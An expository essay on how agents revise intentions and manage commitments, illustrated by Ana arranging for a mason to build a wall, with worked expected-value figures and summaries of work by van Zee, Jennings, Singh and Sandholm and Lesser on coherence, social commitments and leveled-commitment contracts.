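The model separates two kinds of belief. Ana's *strong beliefs* are about what is possible or inevitable, whatever she decides to do. For example, she believes that Ben can build only on cleared ground. Her *weak beliefs* are everything that follows from her strong beliefs once she assumes that she will carry out her intentions. With SB for her strong beliefs, I for her intentions and Cn for "everything that follows from":

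> weak beliefs = Cn(SB ∪ {she does a at time t, for every (a, t) in I})

Her belief that the ground will be clear on Thursday is weak, because the rubble will still be there if she stays indoors on Wednesday evening.

In 1982, Drew McDermott described a problem that can arise without this separation. Dudley plans to rescue Nell, who is tied to a railway track. Once he has a plan, he believes that she will be safe, so he drops the plan as unnecessary. He then believes that she is in danger again, makes the plan again, and repeats the cycle. If Dudley plans only from his strong beliefs, making the plan doesn't convince him that Nell no longer needs rescuing.

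Ana's database is *coherent* if her strong beliefs don't rule out her carrying out all her intentions together. Write pre(…) for the statement that the conditions for doing some actions in sequence are met, and ⊬ for "doesn't imply". The coherence condition for Ana is then:

> SB ⊬ ¬◇ pre(clear rubble, let Ben in, anything, plant roses)

Here "anything" stands for whatever she does on Friday. The condition covers the whole sequence because actions that are possible separately may not be possible together. The robot in van Zee and colleagues' example has enough money for groceries or cleaning equipment, but not both.

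So Ana doesn't have to believe that Ben will come. She only has to avoid believing that he won't.

When she learns something, she revises her strong beliefs before her intentions and without regard to them, so that wanting a wall can't persuade her that Ben is coming. She then revises her intentions by five rules:

1. Her intentions must be coherent with her new beliefs.
2. If she is considering a new intention that is coherent by itself, she adopts it, even if she has to drop all her old ones.
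3. If she can keep all her old intentions as well, she does.
4. She adds nothing else.
5. She drops no more than she has to.

Suppose a neighbour tells Ana on Wednesday afternoon that Ben's van has broken down. She now thinks he may not come, though he may borrow another van. It is still possible that she will do everything she planned, so the rules require her to keep all three intentions.

Her weak beliefs may not change much either. Suppose she believes that she can plant roses against the wall only if it stands, and that it will stand only if Ben comes. If she assumes that she will plant the roses, it follows that Ben will come. She can use this as a working assumption when she chooses the roses, but she would be foolish to use it when deciding whether she needs another mason. Van Zee and colleagues similarly ask whether someone who assumes that she will be in Paris can infer that the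 train still has tickets.

Ben phones at six to say that his van will be off the road all week, but that a mason named Carla could build the wall, and clear the rubble herself, if Ana drives over to see her that evening. Ana can no longer let Ben in, so she drops that intention. She could still clear the rubble, or plant the roses if she saw Carla first, but she can't both clear the rubble and see Carla that evening. The fifth rule allows her to keep either the intention to clear the rubble or the intention to plant the roses. One method that van Zee and colleagues propose would keep the intention to clear the rubble, because it comes sooner.

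If Ana then decides to see Carla after all, she drops the rubble too. But she has already dropped the roses, and none of the rules brings them back. If she had considered Ben's news and the visit to Carla together, she would have kept the roses. Van Zee and colleagues make this point with the example of a trip to the dentist followed by a film. They show that an agent who revises her beliefs and adopts a new intention in one step can keep more than an agent who does so in two.

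Suppose that Ben had not mentioned Carla. Ana would have lost the wall and the roses, but by the fifth rule she would still clear the rubble, because she can. The rules remove intentions that have become impossible but not those that have become pointless. Van Zee and colleagues deliberately leave out the purposes for which people form intentions, and acknowledge that knowing these would let an agent replace an intention instead of just discarding it.

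They also suggest a stricter version, in which the probability that an agent can carry out all her intentions must exceed some threshold. If the threshold were 80% and there were only a 70% chance that Ben comes, Ana would have to change her plans. But this version could rule out sensible plans. Someone with ten unrelated intentions, each 95% likely to be possible, has only about a 60% chance of being able to carry out all of them. The threshold also doesn't account for how bad each failure would be.

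### What a single agent's database leaves out

The database represents only Ana's intentions, and these can only be about her own actions. She can intend to let Ben in but not that he build the wall, so the model cannot represent the commitment that led to the rest of her plans.

In the model, Ben is only part of Ana's surroundings. Each action has a single outcome, so in any picture of the world Ana considers, what happens depends only on what she does. She can be unsure which picture is right, but Ben doesn't make a choice in any of them. The model represents both a broken van and a change of heart simply as the fact that he isn't coming, although she might still talk him out of a change of heart.

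The model also doesn't connect her plans to his. If Ben keeps his own database and drops the wall from it on Wednesday morning, Ana's doesn't change until somebody tells her. Partners in a joint commitment would have to tell each other, but these rules give Ben no reason to. And if he has to give up one of two jobs, the rules treat both choices alike, even if Ana has arranged her week around one and nobody is waiting for the other.

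### When to book a backup

While Ana is still unsure about Ben, whether she should book Carla depends on how likely he is to fail and what a backup costs. Coherence can't settle that. Suppose, with new invented figures, that a wall by Friday is worth £100 to Ana and that Ben has a 70% chance of succeeding. Relying on him alone is then worth £70 on average.

Suppose also that booking Carla in advance costs £20, whether or not Ana turns out to need her, and that if Ben fails, Carla succeeds with probability 0.9. Booking her is then worth:

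> 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 77

If Ben succeeds with probability p, the booking brings Ana an extra 90(1 − p) on average and costs her 20, so it is worth making when p is below 7/9, or about 0.78.

She does better still if Ben always warns her in time when he can't come, because she then pays for Carla only when she needs her:

> 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 100 − 20) = 91

So a reliable warning is worth £14 more to her than an advance booking, and she should spend no more than that on finding out beforehand whether Ben will come. Castelfranchi and Falcone give the general rule that it makes sense to stop gathering evidence about somebody when further evidence would cost more than it is worth.

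Ben's warnings don't have to be perfect. If he warns her in a fraction w of the cases where he fails, waiting for his call is worth £70 + £21w, which is more than £77 as long as w is more than a third.

How often Ben warns Ana depends on why he fails. Each of the four versions of Ben below fails 30% of the time if Ana does nothing about it.

| Why Ben fails | Ana's best response | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
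| His van breaks down, and he phones the evening before. | wait for his call | £91 |
| He forgets, but never if someone reminds him. | remind him | £100, less the trouble of a phone call |
| He takes a better job and is too embarrassed to phone. | book Carla in advance | £77 |
| It rains, which would stop Carla too. | rely on him alone | £70 |

This partly supports Castelfranchi and Falcone against Williamson, because Ana can't work out which response is best from the single figure of 0.7. But once she has worked out how likely a wall is under each response, she can choose by those probabilities and costs alone. Her beliefs about Ben's character matter because she uses them to estimate the probabilities.

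An advance booking also protects Ana if she was wrong to think Ben sincere. Even if he never meant to come, the booking is worth £70 to her, because Carla still succeeds with probability 0.9. Waiting for a warning doesn't protect her in this way, because Ben would have no reason to warn her if he had said yes to keep her in reserve.

### Debts

Ana can also try to make Ben's commitment firmer, for example by getting him to take on a *social commitment*, a publicly recognised obligation to another agent to bring something about. Ben is the debtor and Ana the creditor. Ben can have this obligation without the intention to fulfil it, as when he says he will build the wall while planning to go fishing, or have only the intention, as when he secretly decides to build it as a surprise.

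Computer scientists use such commitments to describe how software agents deal with each other. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a survey of logical methods for distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff group intentions with beliefs and desires as cognitive concepts, and social commitments with teams and organisations as social concepts. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh credits Castelfranchi with using social psychology to clarify the idea of social commitment, though the two still disagree about parts of it.

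A social commitment can go through these stages:

- *Creation*: Ben tells Ana that he will build the wall by Friday, and she accepts.
- *Discharge*: He builds it, and the debt is over.
- *Cancellation*: He withdraws.
- *Release*: Ana tells him that he needn't come.
- *Violation*: Friday passes without a wall, and he has neither withdrawn nor been let off.

Ben can cancel without Ana's agreement, but only she can release him from his obligation. If he could cancel at any time without consequences, the obligation would be of little use to her, so people usually expect someone who cancels to give notice, apologise or pay compensation.

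Ana can follow all these stages without knowing what Ben is thinking. Social commitments are therefore useful against insincerity, because a liar takes on the same obligation as an honest mason. But the obligation changes what Ben does only if he cares about it or if other people hold him to it, for example by taking their business elsewhere. It also doesn't help if he is too ill to work, though his neighbours may then excuse him.

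### Conventions for reconsidering

A commitment doesn't settle when Ben should reconsider it. In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings therefore distinguishes commitments, which are pledges to do something, from *conventions*, which specify when to reassess a commitment and what to do then. He rewrites Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a persistent goal as one such convention. He objects to building these conditions into the definition of commitment, because the definition then can't describe someone who fanatically pursues a goal he knows is hopeless. If the two are kept separate, the same pledge can be combined with different conventions.

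Jennings also wants conventions to cover how people who back out treat their partners. In his model of joint responsibility, partners commit themselves to a shared plan as well as a shared goal. They re-examine the plan if they find that it won't produce the result they want, that they can't carry it out, or that somebody hasn't carried it out properly. He reports that software agents managing an electricity network coordinated well under this model, even in unpredictable conditions.

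Ana needs a convention under which Ben warns her before he is certain that he can't come. With the figures above, Carla is worth booking once Ben's chance of coming falls below about 78%. If his van fails to start one morning in three, he should phone Ana on Wednesday, even though he fully intends to come and probably will. If he only had to report that the job was impossible, he wouldn't phone until the van failed to start on Thursday morning, when it would be too late to get Carla.

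A convention like this needs no enforcement if Ben wants to cooperate, but an insincere Ben can ignore it. It works better if he has to confirm by a fixed time, say six on Wednesday. If Ana hears nothing by then, she books Carla, which protects her whether he has forgotten or changed his mind. An insincere Ben could still confirm falsely, but he would have to lie to her a second time.

### Paying to leave

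Ben may also want to be able to back out if something better turns up, which a fully binding contract doesn't allow. A contract could instead list the circumstances that excuse him, but there are too many to list, and Ana can't always check whether they have occurred. For example, she can't tell over the phone whether he is really ill.

Sandholm and Lesser's *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* proposes contracts that either side can leave for any reason by paying the other a stated penalty. Suppose Ben can leave until Wednesday evening by paying Ana £30. If he does, Ana can still book Carla, which is worth £70 to her. Ben's wall would have been worth £100, so the £30 makes up the difference.

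If another customer offers Ben work worth £10 more to him than the wall, he stays, because leaving would cost him £30. If the work is worth £50 more, he leaves, pays the £30 and is still £20 better off, and Ana is no worse off on average. Under a fully binding contract, he would have had to turn down the extra £50. With no penalty, he would have left for the extra £10 and cost Ana £30.

Sandholm and Lesser show that such contracts can make a deal worthwhile for both sides when no fully binding contract would. A mason who expects better offers may refuse a binding contract for Tuesday but agree to one he can leave for a known penalty.

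People can also try to exploit the penalties. Sandholm and Lesser (2002) point out in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* that someone who wants to leave may wait, hoping that the other side leaves first, since he would then be free and collect a penalty instead of paying one. They show that the contracts still raise everyone's expected payoff. But if Ben suspects that Ana is about to cancel, he may say nothing on Wednesday even though he no longer wants to come, and she would lose her chance to book Carla.

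A penalty that rises over time would give him a reason to warn Ana early. She loses the whole £100 if he doesn't come on Thursday and hasn't warned her, so he could owe her £30 for withdrawing by Wednesday evening and £100 for withdrawing later. If he also has to pay the £100 when his van breaks down, he has a reason to get it serviced, but he may charge more for the job because he is taking on more of the risk.

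Exit penalties also discourage insincere commitments. If Ben already plans to go fishing on Thursday, saying yes on Tuesday will cost him at least £30, so he has a reason to refuse. A yes from him is therefore better evidence that he means to come. It isn't proof, because keeping Ana in reserve may be worth more than £30 to him.

This assumes that Ben will pay. If he refuses, Ana probably won't go to court over £30, and if he foresees this, the penalty has little effect on him. She could ask him for a deposit on Tuesday and return it when the wall is finished. She would then have nothing to collect, but Ben would have to trust her to give the money back.
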